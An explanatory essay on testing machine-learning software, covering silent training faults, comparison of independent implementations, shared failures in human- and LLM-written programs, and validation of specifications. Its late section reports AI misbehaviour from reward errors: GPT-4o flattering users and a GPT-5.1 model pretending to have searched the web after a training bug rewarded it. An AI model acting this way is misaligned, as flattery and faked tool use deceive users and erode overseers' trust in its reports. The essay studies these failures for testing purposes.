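The low figure for memorising a batch is the most useful result here, because this check is so often recommended. Many of the faults don't stop the loss from falling. For example, a network that ignores half its input can usually still memorise a few examples.

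The picture-swapping check also found a real fault in the GCViT network of the widely used library timm. The network cuts each picture into windows and gives every window some information about its whole picture. With two pictures of two windows each, the windows came from pictures 1, 1, 2, 2, but the code gave them information about pictures 1, 2, 1, 2. Predictions therefore depended on which other pictures were in the batch. Gwardys notes that nobody could have seen this from the loss or accuracy curves.

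The 78% is a poor guide to real faults in general. Gwardys went through 27 silent faults from two public collections and judged that only six could be found by testing an untrained model. Gwardys could rebuild five of those six, and torchtest2 flagged all five. Most of the other 21 were in the training loop, the data preparation or the software that divides work among processors, whereas the planted faults were all in the parts that torchtest2 checks: the model, the loss and the optimiser.

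### Learning the rules from healthy runs

Large training runs are particularly hard to judge from their curves. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) lists runs that unexpectedly go off course among the failures that give no clear signal. Jiang and colleagues, who built TTrace, show a faulty program whose loss and gradient size stayed close to those of a correct one for many steps.

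*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts from a fault in the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights. Hugging Face trained it in 2022 on 384 graphics processors over three and a half months. The training program split most layers across the processors but kept a full copy of some small normalisation layers on each. These copies should have stayed identical. The program also clipped gradients, shrinking any that were too large, but a mistake in the DeepSpeed library made it clip the copied layers' gradients on the first processor only. The copies drifted apart while the loss and accuracy looked normal.

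The developers found the fault by luck after ten days, while investigating another error. Jiang and colleagues give figures of 4 to 12 days for the repair. When they reproduced the fault in a small model, merging the copies raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

Their tool, TrainCheck, would have needed a rule that the copies must be equal. It finds such rules itself:

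1. It runs healthy example programs, such as official tutorials, and records function calls and changes to the model and optimiser.
2. It proposes rules from a few templates. Two values must always be equal, for instance, or one function call must always follow another.
3. It compares the cases where a proposed rule held with those where it failed, and looks for a condition that separates them. It discards the rule if it finds none.
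4. It checks the remaining rules while a new program trains.

In the example run for BLOOM, weights on different processors were equal in only about one comparison in 39, so a tool that discarded rules with many exceptions would have discarded the rule that these weights should match. But the weights were always equal if they belonged to a layer that the program had marked as undivided, so TrainCheck kept the rule with that condition. It needed only two processors to learn the rule. In a reproduction of the BLOOM fault, it raised an alarm at the third training step, one step after clipping began.

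Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent faults, and TrainCheck caught 18 of them within one step of the fault taking effect. Detectors that monitored the loss, the accuracy and the size of the gradients together caught two, both in models that had stopped learning. This is strong evidence for monitoring what the program does at each training step, not just the curves.

The rule about equal copies follows from how the program divides the work, much like the necessary relations that Xie and colleagues distinguished from merely expected ones. TrainCheck cannot make that distinction, because it learns its rules only from examples. On one faulty program it reported 100 violations, of which 52 pointed to the fault. The rest included violations of a rule that a certain setting must be 0.5, which was just the value in the example program. On healthy programs the false positive rate was below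 2% when TrainCheck had learned from five or six similar programs. If all the examples shared a fault, however, TrainCheck would learn the faulty behaviour as a rule.

### Predicting the loss of a large run

For large language models, developers can also predict where the loss curve should end. The loss tends to fall towards a floor in a regular way as computation grows, so they fit a formula to small runs and extend it to larger ones. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 says that the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

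Suppose three runs, each with 100 times the computation of the one before, end at losses of 3.7, 2.7 and 2.2. These losses fit a pattern in which the excess over a floor of 1.7 halves each time, from 2 to 1 to 0.5. The next run should end at 1.95. If it ends at 2.05, something has gone wrong at the larger scale. The cause could be a fault like the one that summed gradients from different processors instead of averaging them, or a learning rate that doesn't suit a larger model.

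The prediction is only a partial oracle, because the small runs use the same code as the large one. If a fault adds 0.1 to the loss at every size, the small runs end at 3.8, 2.8 and 2.3. The formula then predicts 2.05 for the large run, and the faulty program reaches that loss. A match is evidence that nothing new broke at the larger scale, but it doesn't rule out a fault that also affected the small runs.

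### Sound methods that break the rules

Most of these rules come from experience with existing methods, and a new method can break them for good reasons. The small network with the loss (*ab* − 1)² never trains if both weights start at zero. But if *a* starts at 0 and *b* at 1, the gradient is −2 for *a* and 0 for *b*. The first step changes only *a*, and then *b* gets a nonzero gradient too.

Many well-designed networks deliberately start some weights at zero. This was one reason the first version of torchtest2 failed 21 of the 103 healthy models. Gwardys changed the tool to only warn about a zero gradient, and the frozen version failed 11 of the 191 new models, or 6%.

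Some of the remaining alarms correctly detect something the designers intended. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, compares every picture in a batch with every caption, so it fails the check that examples must not affect each other. The user has to know this and switch the check off. Gwardys sensibly suggests comparing reports from before and after a change to the code, since a new warning is more informative than one that was always there. That doesn't help much with the first version of a new method.

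### Faults behind normal curves

The opposite error, passing a faulty run, is probably more serious. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training software before long runs. In September and October 2026, the system found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five language models, and 32 of them were silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed the system's convergence checks, which require a run to follow its recipe and train stably. Of the 32 silent problems, 29 were first found by checks that compared a single part of training with a trusted reference, and only one by the convergence checks.

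In one case, the program loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with some of its weight matrices transposed (rows and columns swapped). The matrices were square, so their shapes still matched. The loss began at 17.08 instead of 1.48, then fell as it should, and the run passed. Even assigning equal probability to each of the about 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would have given a loss of only 12.2. Checking the first loss would easily have caught the error, but for a pretrained model the tester has to get the expected value from the original model.

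Other faults could not show up in any such number. The program for GLM-5.3-Flash left the token that ends a reply out of the loss, so the model was not learning when to stop. The training loss averages over only the tokens included in it, so it could not reflect this failure. The conversation-layout fault that Tran and Dang found despite healthy-looking curves was also in the preparation of the text.

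In a third case, the program stored weights in a format where neighbouring values are 0.4% to 0.8% apart. Most updates were smaller than half that gap, so rounding cancelled them, and 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step did not. The loss looked normal, and a check that each layer changes at all could also have passed, since the other 8% did change.

Wen and colleagues caught such faults by recomputing individual steps or comparing them with the model's official release. This is closer to using a second implementation than to watching a training curve, and it requires something to compare with. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no reference implementation in the software versions they tested, so the gradient comparison could not show whether its layers were correct.

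## What agreement and disagreement between implementations show

Comparing a program with a trusted reference has exposed many of the faults that did not show in training curves. Such a comparison can mislead, because separately written programs may share a mistake and agree on a wrong output. A tester may also look for a fault that isn't there, since correct programs can differ. Engineers have measured shared mistakes several times, though mostly in programs that are not learners. Harmless differences are a bigger problem for learners than for most other software.

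### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known measurement comes from Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether an imaginary missile defence system should launch an interceptor. It returns 241 yes-or-no values for each input.

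Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from the 28th program's.

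Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

The statistical test starts from each version's failure rate, *p*ᵢ. If failures are independent, the probability *P*₀ that no version fails on an input is the product of 1 − *p*ᵢ over the versions. The probability *P*₁ that exactly one fails is the sum of *P*₀*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ) over the versions. Two or more therefore fail with probability *P* = 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. Over *n* inputs, the number of coincident failures should be around *nP*, with a standard deviation of √(*nP*(1 − *P*)), which is about 11 here. The observed number was 100 standard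 deviations above *nP*, and Knight and Leveson's threshold for rejecting independence was 2.33.

They found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, but more than one programmer checked only one of these cases. This mistake made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on 37 of the same inputs.

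These results are a bigger problem for someone who wants a nearly perfect system than for a tester. The published counts imply that two randomly chosen versions failed together on about 13 of the million inputs, where independence predicts 0.4. But the average version failed on about 700, so when one version was wrong, a randomly chosen second version was right about 98% of the time, and comparing the two would have exposed the failure. Leaving out the worst version, which produced half of all the failures, lowers this figure to 96 or 97%. No comparison could reveal a mistake that all 28 programs shared. Knight and Leveson thought such a mistake possible but very unlikely.

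### The dispute

Engineers were already relying on paired programs. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and Swedish State Railways turned signals red if its two programs disagreed. Some engineers also argued that two versions would let them run huge numbers of tests without working out the correct answers. People now make the same argument for checking a learner with a second implementation.

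Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of the approach, and three former students objected to the experiment. They said that the programmers had followed no common development method and that 200 tests were too few. They also argued that better practice would have removed most of the faults before the main experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that nobody had shown this. Avizienis's later experiment used six programs and 1,000 test inputs. It found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, but its published results did not include a test of whether failures were independent. Counting identical faults can't show whether they were, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input.

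The 20 programs written for a NASA experiment did not fail independently either. This experiment is better evidence because programmers at four universities used a development method close to the one Avizienis recommended, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team.

Mark Joseph, another critic, complained that Knight and Leveson counted versions as failing together even when their wrong outputs differed. They replied that a system without a correct majority has failed whether or not the wrong outputs match. That is a good answer for an aircraft, which needs a correct output. But Joseph's definition is the right one for testing, because a tester who compares two programs only has to notice a difference, so the figure of 1,255 probably overstates how many failures a comparison would miss.

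Despite the shared failures, voting lowered the failure rate from about 0.07% of inputs for a single version to 0.004% for a group of three. Critical systems need much lower rates, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at those rates.

### Why isolated programmers fail together

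Programs written in complete isolation from each other can fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee formalized this in 1985 by defining θ(*x*) as the proportion of all the programs people might write that fail on input *x*.

1. A randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input with probability *p*, the average of θ over all inputs.
2. Two independently chosen programs both fail on a particular input *x* with probability θ(*x*)².
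3. Over all inputs, the probability that both fail is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average plus the variance:

P(both fail) = *p*² + Var(θ)

If two implementations each fail with probability *p*, and their failures are independent, both fail on a randomly chosen input with probability *p*². If some inputs are harder than others, the probability of a joint failure is *p*² plus the variance of the failure probability across inputs. A variance is never negative, so joint failures are at least as common as they would be under independence, and the two probabilities are equal only if every input is equally hard.

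Suppose 1% of inputs each cause half of all versions to fail, and the rest cause no failures. Then the average failure probability *p* is 0.005. If versions failed independently, two randomly chosen versions would both fail on 25 inputs in a million. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.5², or 2,500 in a million, which is 100 times higher.

A majority vote among three versions would be no more reliable here than a single program. Each version has an even chance of failing on a hard input, so the majority is also wrong half the time, and the vote fails on the same 0.5% of inputs overall. Comparing two versions works much better, because exactly one of them fails on half of the hard inputs and the tester sees a difference. If 95% of versions failed on each hard input instead, both would be wrong on about 90% of those inputs, and the comparison would reveal a difference on fewer than one in ten.

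Using different methods for the two programs can make them less likely to fail on the same inputs. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller published this extension in 1989.

### An averaging mistake in several training libraries

A fault in software for training language models fits this account. A large batch of text may not fit into a processor's memory, so programs split it into small batches, add up the gradients and update the weights once at the end. This method, called gradient accumulation, should have the same effect as processing the whole batch at once.

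Suppose one small batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2, and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1. The mean over all 100 tokens is (10 × 2 + 90 × 1)/100, or 1.1. The faulty programs averaged the two means and got 1.5. The gradients were also wrong, because each token in the short batch counted nine times as much as a token in the long one. The same error had occurred in Keras's reported average loss over batches of different sizes, but it did not affect training. Both calculations give the same result when the batches contain equal numbers of tokens, so a test on uniform artificial data would not reveal the error.

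According to *Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael Han, 2024), somebody noticed the discrepancy in 2021, and Benjamin Marie noticed it again in October 2024. The Hans, who develop the training library Unsloth, publicised the cause on 15 October. When they removed the division by the number of tokens, the loss curves matched, which showed that the mistake was in that division. A popular explanation had been that rounding errors build up when a program adds many gradients, but greater precision had not removed the gap.

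Their proof that the faulty average is always too high assumes that every text has the same total loss, regardless of length. But if the 10-token text has a mean loss of 1 and the 90-token text a mean loss of 2, the correct average is 1.9, and the faulty program still gets 1.5, which is too low.

A day after the Hans' post, Hugging Face confirmed the fault in the training program of its widely used transformers library (*Fixing Gradient Accumulation*, 2024). On 25 October, PyTorch corrected it in the fine-tuning library torchtune (*Normalize CE loss by total number of (non-padding) tokens*, 2024). Two months later, mirceamironenco corrected a related error in how torchtune scaled gradients across several processors (*Fix gradient scaling to account for world_size normalization*, 2024).

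The Hans called the problem universal, and muellerzr (2024), a member of the transformers team, wrote in the post *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* that most training frameworks had it. The corrections to transformers, Unsloth and torchtune confirm it for those three. Their mistakes were not independent, since Unsloth builds on the transformers training program. All three also use PyTorch's loss function, which by default averages over the tokens it receives, and this made the mistake easy to make. But it was avoidable. Cerebras correctly tells programmers to count tokens over the whole batch in its undated guide, *Training with number of tokens loss scaling*.

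A tester who compared transformers with torchtune could have got the same wrong update from both. Comparing runs of one library with and without gradient accumulation exposed the fault, because that setting should not change the loss. After the fix, the two losses agreed to about five decimal places in muellerzr's test.

### Versions written by language models

Writing a second version used to take a lot of work. Coding agents have made it much easier, so it is worth knowing whether the versions they write share faults.

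In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the same specification. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

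The excess is smaller than in 1986, but the pattern is worse for a tester. In 121 of the 210 pairs where both versions failed at least once, the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs. This count is possible only if sixteen versions all failed on the same inputs and two others matched each other. Comparing two of the sixteen would reveal no failures unless their wrong outputs differed. Different programming languages did not prevent this, as 81 of the 121 matching pairs were written in two languages.

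Most of the shared failures involved circles. Two conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle may contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of 5.05.

Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of the original average came from a single version with 10,469 failures, which any two good versions would outvote. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs. According to Shape of Code, the agents' programs failed less often than the students' programs did in 1986, but so did programs that people wrote in later experiments.

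*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested shorter programs but many more of them. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 contest problems in five languages. If two solutions fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests, they should share *F*₁*F*₂/*T* failures on average by chance. Two solutions that each fail three of ten tests should therefore share 0.9 failures on average, and the probability that they fail the same three is 1 in 120.

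On average, 65.9% of the pairs of solutions to a problem failed together significantly more often than they would by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, the figure was 71.8%. Using different models reduced the overlap somewhat, but changing the prompt made almost no difference. A vote among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When all five came from the same model, the gain was only 24% of what independent failures would have given. The twelve models included old and small ones such as Claude 3 Haiku, so current models may do better.

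Agreement is still useful evidence. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models wrote programs for 164 small problems. On 147 of the problems, all four programs behaved alike, and 95.2% of the agreed solutions were correct. On the other 17, the most common behaviour was correct only 52.9% of the time. Seven solutions were therefore wrong despite unanimous agreement and eight were wrong without it, so a tester who inspected only the disagreements would have missed almost half of the mistakes.

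Models may make the same mistakes because they learn from the same public code, including its bugs. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), seven models completed bug-prone code, and 44% of the bugs they produced were identical to historical ones. It is unclear whether better models will share fewer mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often on question-answering benchmarks, but Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models' failures in code were more distinctive.

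Models can also agree on how to read a specification that contradicts itself. In *FCP* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models wrote programs from prompts with conflicting requirements and resolved the conflicts the same way. In one task, the programs by Haiku and Sonnet made the same calls on all 1,441 runs. Three models from one company are not very diverse, but their agreement still gave no sign that the prompt was flawed.

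### Correct programs that disagree

Suppose two programmers each write a correct 3-nearest-neighbour classifier for the botanist. One stores leaf lengths in centimetres and the other in decimetres. For a leaf of 4.5 centimetres, the plants at 2 and 7 centimetres tie for third nearest. Ties go to the earlier row, so the first program returns A. The second program computes the distances as 0.45 − 0.2 and 0.7 − 0.45. Both should be 0.25, but in standard double precision the second subtraction gives 0.24999999999999994. The second program therefore finds no tie, chooses the plant at 7 centimetres and returns B.

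When two correct programs compare a calculated number with another number, rounding can make them take different branches. Their outputs can then differ completely, no matter how small the rounding error was. Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson called this the consistent comparison problem.

Allowing a tolerance changes where two programs can disagree but does not eliminate the disagreement. If both programs treat distances within 0.001 of each other as tied, they can still disagree when the distances differ by almost exactly 0.001.

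In an earlier experiment, different orders of calculation had made versions seem to fail, so Knight and Leveson gave every programmer the same function for comparing numbers with limited precision. Four programmers used it to compare the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This works equally well in exact arithmetic, but the cosines of 0.001 and 0.002 radians are the same to five decimal places, so a comparison with limited precision may treat the two angles as equal.

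Knight and Leveson counted this as a fault and blamed it on a poor understanding of numerical analysis. Ron and colleagues found a very similar case but blamed it on an ambiguous specification. Their reference program compared an angle with a number just below π, while some versions compared the complementary angle with a number just above π.

Learners make such comparisons constantly. A program that builds a decision tree, for example, starts with the feature that best separates the classes. If two features are almost equally good, rounding can determine which one the program chooses, and the rest of the tree depends on that choice.

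### 696 comparisons and no identified bug

Herbold and Tunkel measured how often established programs disagree. They searched the documentation of classifiers in scikit-learn, Weka, Spark MLlib and Caret for settings that should make different implementations behave identically. No algorithm had the same default settings in all its implementations, and for decision trees they found no matching settings at all. They ran the resulting 87 pairs of programs on the training and test halves of four small data sets, for a total of 696 comparisons. Where both programs provided the scores behind their predictions, such as class probabilities, they compared those too.

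| What they compared | Comparisons | Any difference | Statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted classes | 696 | 65.6% | 9.6% |
| Scores, with a tolerance of 0.001 | 432 | 72.4% | 32.6% |

Many of the differences came from algorithms that make no random choices. No two implementations of the linear support vector machine gave the same results, although the problem almost always has a single best solution. Other differences were tiny. For one version of naive Bayes, two toolkits scored the same case 0.499 and 0.501, and so put it in different classes.

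Herbold and Tunkel could not infer a single bug from comparing the four toolkits. A toolkit with a bug should stand out by disagreeing with all the others, but usually several toolkits disagreed with one another. The cause could have been an undocumented setting, a detail that the published algorithm leaves open or a shortcut for speed. To find out, they would have needed to study the source code of all four toolkits with nearly the expertise of the core developers.

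Looking only at statistically significant differences doesn't solve the problem. Herbold and Tunkel estimate that chance could explain about half of the significant differences in classes. That estimate makes sense for programs that make random choices, but two correct deterministic programs with the same specification should not differ at all. Two programs could also disagree on every case and still pass a significance test that compares only how many cases each program puts into each class.

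Alebiosu and colleagues found real faults in similar classifiers by voting, but they also matched settings hidden in the code and then read the programs that disagreed with the majority. For support vector machines, a tester could instead compute each model's duality gap to see which toolkit came closest to the best solution, provided that they all minimised the same objective.

### Telling a fault from chance

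In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (2020), Pham, who had led the work on CRADLE, and another team measured how much neural networks vary between identical training runs. Accuracy differed by up to 10.8 percentage points, even after the team excluded weak models. Differences in how the libraries carried out the calculations on their own caused gaps of up to 2.9 points.

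Some of this variation comes from the test data. Keller Jordan reported in 2023 that networks trained in repeated runs on two standard image collections had noticeably different scores on a fixed test set, but would have differed very little on an unlimited supply of similar pictures. A larger test set can therefore make two programs easier to compare.

The variation between runs determines how many runs a comparison needs. Suppose a correct program's scores vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of σ = 0.3 points, and a fault lowers the average score by Δ = 0.2 points. A tester trains each version *n* times and compares the averages.

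1. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*).
2. To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5%, the tester reports a fault only if the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors.
3. To detect a real fault 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors above that limit, or 2.8 in total.
4. Setting Δ equal to 2.8σ√(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

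*n* = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/Δ²

For these numbers, *n* is 35.3, so the tester needs 36 runs of each version. Smaller faults quickly become very expensive to detect:

| Loss of accuracy from the fault | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 16 |
| 0.2 points | 36 |
| 0.1 points | about 140 |
| 0.05 points | about 570 |

If a run takes a day on one machine, detecting a loss of 0.2 points takes 72 machine-days, so people often settle for one run of each implementation.

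Finding no significant difference doesn't show that the versions are equivalent. A tester needs about 39 runs of each to show at the 5% level that they differ by less than 0.2 points, assuming the true difference is zero and again accepting a 20% risk of failing to show it.

Using the same seed for both versions usually doesn't give them the same starting weights and data order, because different libraries turn one seed into different random numbers. Even with identical starts, rounding differences can grow during training. In the study by Tran and Dang, the held-out losses of two training loops that used numbat's arithmetic differed from numbat's own by 0.060% and 0.151% on average. The difference between numbat and PyTorch was about as large, at 0.134%, so it may be no more than ordinary variation.

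### Reference runs and exact repetition

In the MLPerf Training benchmark, companies compete to train a given model to a target quality as fast as possible, and they may write their own optimised programs. To check that these programs still do the same training, the organisers run a reference program repeatedly with different seeds and record how much data it needs to reach the target. They compare each company's runs with these reference convergence points, so all the companies share one set of reference runs.

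Sharing the reference runs saves work. If the reference average is known almost exactly, the tester in the example needs only 18 runs of the new version, instead of 36 runs of each version. But the MLPerf check flags only programs that reach the target suspiciously quickly, because these might have an unfair advantage. A fault that slows training can pass the check, and the company just gets a worse time.

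Programmers can also try to remove chance variation by making training bitwise reproducible, so that two runs give exactly the same weights. A fixed seed isn't enough for this, because graphics processors often add numbers in whatever order they become available. The program has to use operations that run in a fixed order, which may be slower. PyTorch has a setting that does this and reports an error if an operation has no fixed-order version.

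Exact repetition is very useful when a programmer reorganises code without meaning to change what it computes. One run before the change and one after are enough, because any difference means the change affected the calculation. Exact repetition doesn't help in comparing PyTorch with a separately written library, since two correct programs may add the same numbers in different orders and get slightly different results from rounding. A differing digit also doesn't show which program is right or whether the difference matters.

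### How much a comparison should change a tester's mind

The value of a comparison depends on how often faulty and correct programs disagree. Suppose 10% of pairs of implementations contain a fault that matters for the data being used, and such a fault makes the two programs disagree 90% of the time. The table shows how likely a fault is when the programs agree and when they disagree.

| How often correct pairs disagree | Chance of a fault after disagreement | Chance of a fault after agreement |
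|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 14% | 2.7% |

If most of the disagreements that Herbold and Tunkel saw were harmless, their exact comparison of classes resembles the bottom row, where a disagreement hardly changes the odds of a fault. Comparing single calculations across several libraries, with a sensible tolerance, is probably much closer to the top row. Agreement is less reassuring when implementations share faults. If faults led to disagreement only half the time, the chance of a fault after agreement in the top row would rise from 1.1% to 5.3%.

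Nobody has measured these rates for learners. To find out how strongly agreement suggests that programs are correct, researchers could ask many programmers and several AI models to write the same learner, including a training loop for texts of different lengths. They would have to check the programs against hand-worked cases, proofs or duality gaps, because a majority vote would miss mistakes that most of the programs share. They should also record how often two versions return the same wrong answer, not just how often both fail.

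To estimate how often disagreement comes from a fault, someone could randomly sample Herbold and Tunkel's 457 differing comparisons and read the code to find the cause of each difference. Even 50 cases would help, because if none of them came from a fault, the proportion of faults among all 457 would very likely be below 6%.

For whole training runs, the gradient-accumulation mistake would be a good first fault to reintroduce for the experiment that Tran and Dang propose, because the faulty code and its correction are public. Each version would need runs with many seeds.

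## Who decides whether the specification was right

Comparing implementations can show, at best, that a program follows its specification. Ten teams could implement the same learner without a mistake and still get a model nobody wants, because the objective, the data or the reward was wrong.

Suppose species A is edible and species B is poisonous, and the botanist's neighbours begin to use the classifier to pick plants for salad. If 20% of the plants with a certain leaf length are species B, the most accurate prediction for that length is A, and a faultless program returns it. One in five of the plants they pick is then poisonous. If eating a poisonous plant is 50 times as bad as throwing away an edible one, the program should return A only when the chance of species B is below 1 in 51. Setting this threshold requires someone who knows what the predictions are for, because it can't be worked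 out from the code or the held-out score.

In engineering, verification means checking a program against its specification, and validation means checking that it meets people's needs. Seca applies this distinction to relations between runs, treating a broken necessary relation as a verification issue and a broken expected relation as a validation issue. Weyuker's tester who misreads the specification has a different problem, because the specification itself may be good.

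MartiRank's specification left the order of tied rows open, but Murphy and colleagues could settle it with the program's developers. That works well if the developers know what the users need. For a chatbot with millions of users, it is much less clear whom to ask.

### A reward with the wrong sign

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a training run at OpenAI that went wrong overnight. The researchers wanted GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. Nobody can write down such a tone as a formula, so human labellers picked the best of four continuations of each passage. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices and gave each continuation *y* a score *r*(*y*). The training program then adjusted GPT-2 to produce continuations with higher scores.

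Cheerful nonsense might also score well, so the program subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original GPT-2. If the original model produces *y* with probability ρ(*y*) and the new one with probability π(*y*), the program maximises the average of

*r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/ρ(*y*))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model produces each continuation with a probability proportional to ρ(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β).

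While reorganising the code, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same mistake also reversed the sign of the penalty. So the program kept GPT-2 close to natural English while pushing the score as low as possible. In effect, the best model was now proportional to ρ(*y*) exp(−*r*(*y*)/β).

A made-up example shows how drastic this is. Let β be 1, and suppose GPT-2 produces only three kinds of continuation:

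| Continuation | Original share | Score | Share with the correct sign | Share with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 30% | 2 | 76% | 0.2% |
| Neutral | 69.9% | 0 | 24% | 3% |
| Sexually explicit | 0.1% | −10 | almost 0% | 97% |

OpenAI had told the labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, but GPT-2 soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop training, like the cord that lets any worker in Toyota's factories stop the production line.

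The sign error was a fault in the code, so verification could have caught it. Running one training step with the same seed before and after the reorganisation would have shown a difference, although the reorganisation was not supposed to change the calculation. A tester could also have raised the score of one continuation and checked that training made it more likely. In a separate experiment with a known reward function, the team used mathematics to estimate the highest average reward that a model could reach at each distance from the original. Comparing a run with that estimate would have been another check, because a run with the wrong sign would have ended far below it.

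Several other checks would probably have passed. Gradient checking would have found no error, because the computed gradient would have matched the reversed loss. A test that added a constant to every score would also have passed, because the constant doesn't change which model is best, whichever sign the loss has. The reward model would have scored well on held-out data because it was predicting the labellers' choices correctly. A plot of the average reward would have revealed the fault only if the program recorded the reward before reversing it.

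### Training errors in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the behaviour to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's slightly earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

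This can happen even when the code has no bugs. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 3 points above the honest one. If the ratings have weight *w* and the main reward has weight 1 − *w*, the honest answer leads by 1 − 4*w*. It therefore scores higher than the flattering answer when *w* is 0.2, but lower when *w* is 0.3.

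The update's scores on OpenAI's test datasets were generally good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. It later called that decision wrong. The users' response was a poor check on the new reward because the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the reward used.

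OpenAI also had a written standard for how its models should behave, the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The training program failed by that standard, even though it may have worked perfectly as measured by the reward. Whether this was a failure of verification or of validation therefore depends on whether the Model Spec or the reward counts as the specification.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, from GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The cause was a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to favour answers containing one of these words over answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblin mentions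 were about 78 times as frequent per response with that personality as without it.

The habit spread to responses without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI thinks reusing model-written text as training examples reinforced it. The company learned of the problem from people rather than from a falling score. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in the investigation. Once somebody had named the words, counting them was easy. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it picked up the habit too.

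Some recent errors were technical mistakes in training rather than errors in the choice of reward. A forum post by Jayjader quotes OpenAI on a training bug in GPT-5.1 that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. The model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched, and this accounted for most of its deceptive behaviour after release. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error at Anthropic exposed part of the written reasoning of three models to the reward function and went unnoticed for a long time.

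### The user as the only judge

Users and staff noticed the goblins before any metric showed them. This fits the earlier argument in *You Are the Only Possible Oracle* (Groce, Kulesza and colleagues, 2014) that for many learners only the end user can tell whether an output is right. For example, only the owner of an inbox knows where each e-mail belongs. The paper therefore defines a failure as any output that the user marks as wrong.

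Users have little time for testing, so the team tried three ways of directing them to likely failures. They recruited 48 people, none of them computer science majors, and gave them a support vector machine that sorted newsgroup messages into four topics with 85% accuracy. In each session, a participant had ten minutes to look for mistakes in 200 messages, about 30 of which the classifier had put in the wrong topic.

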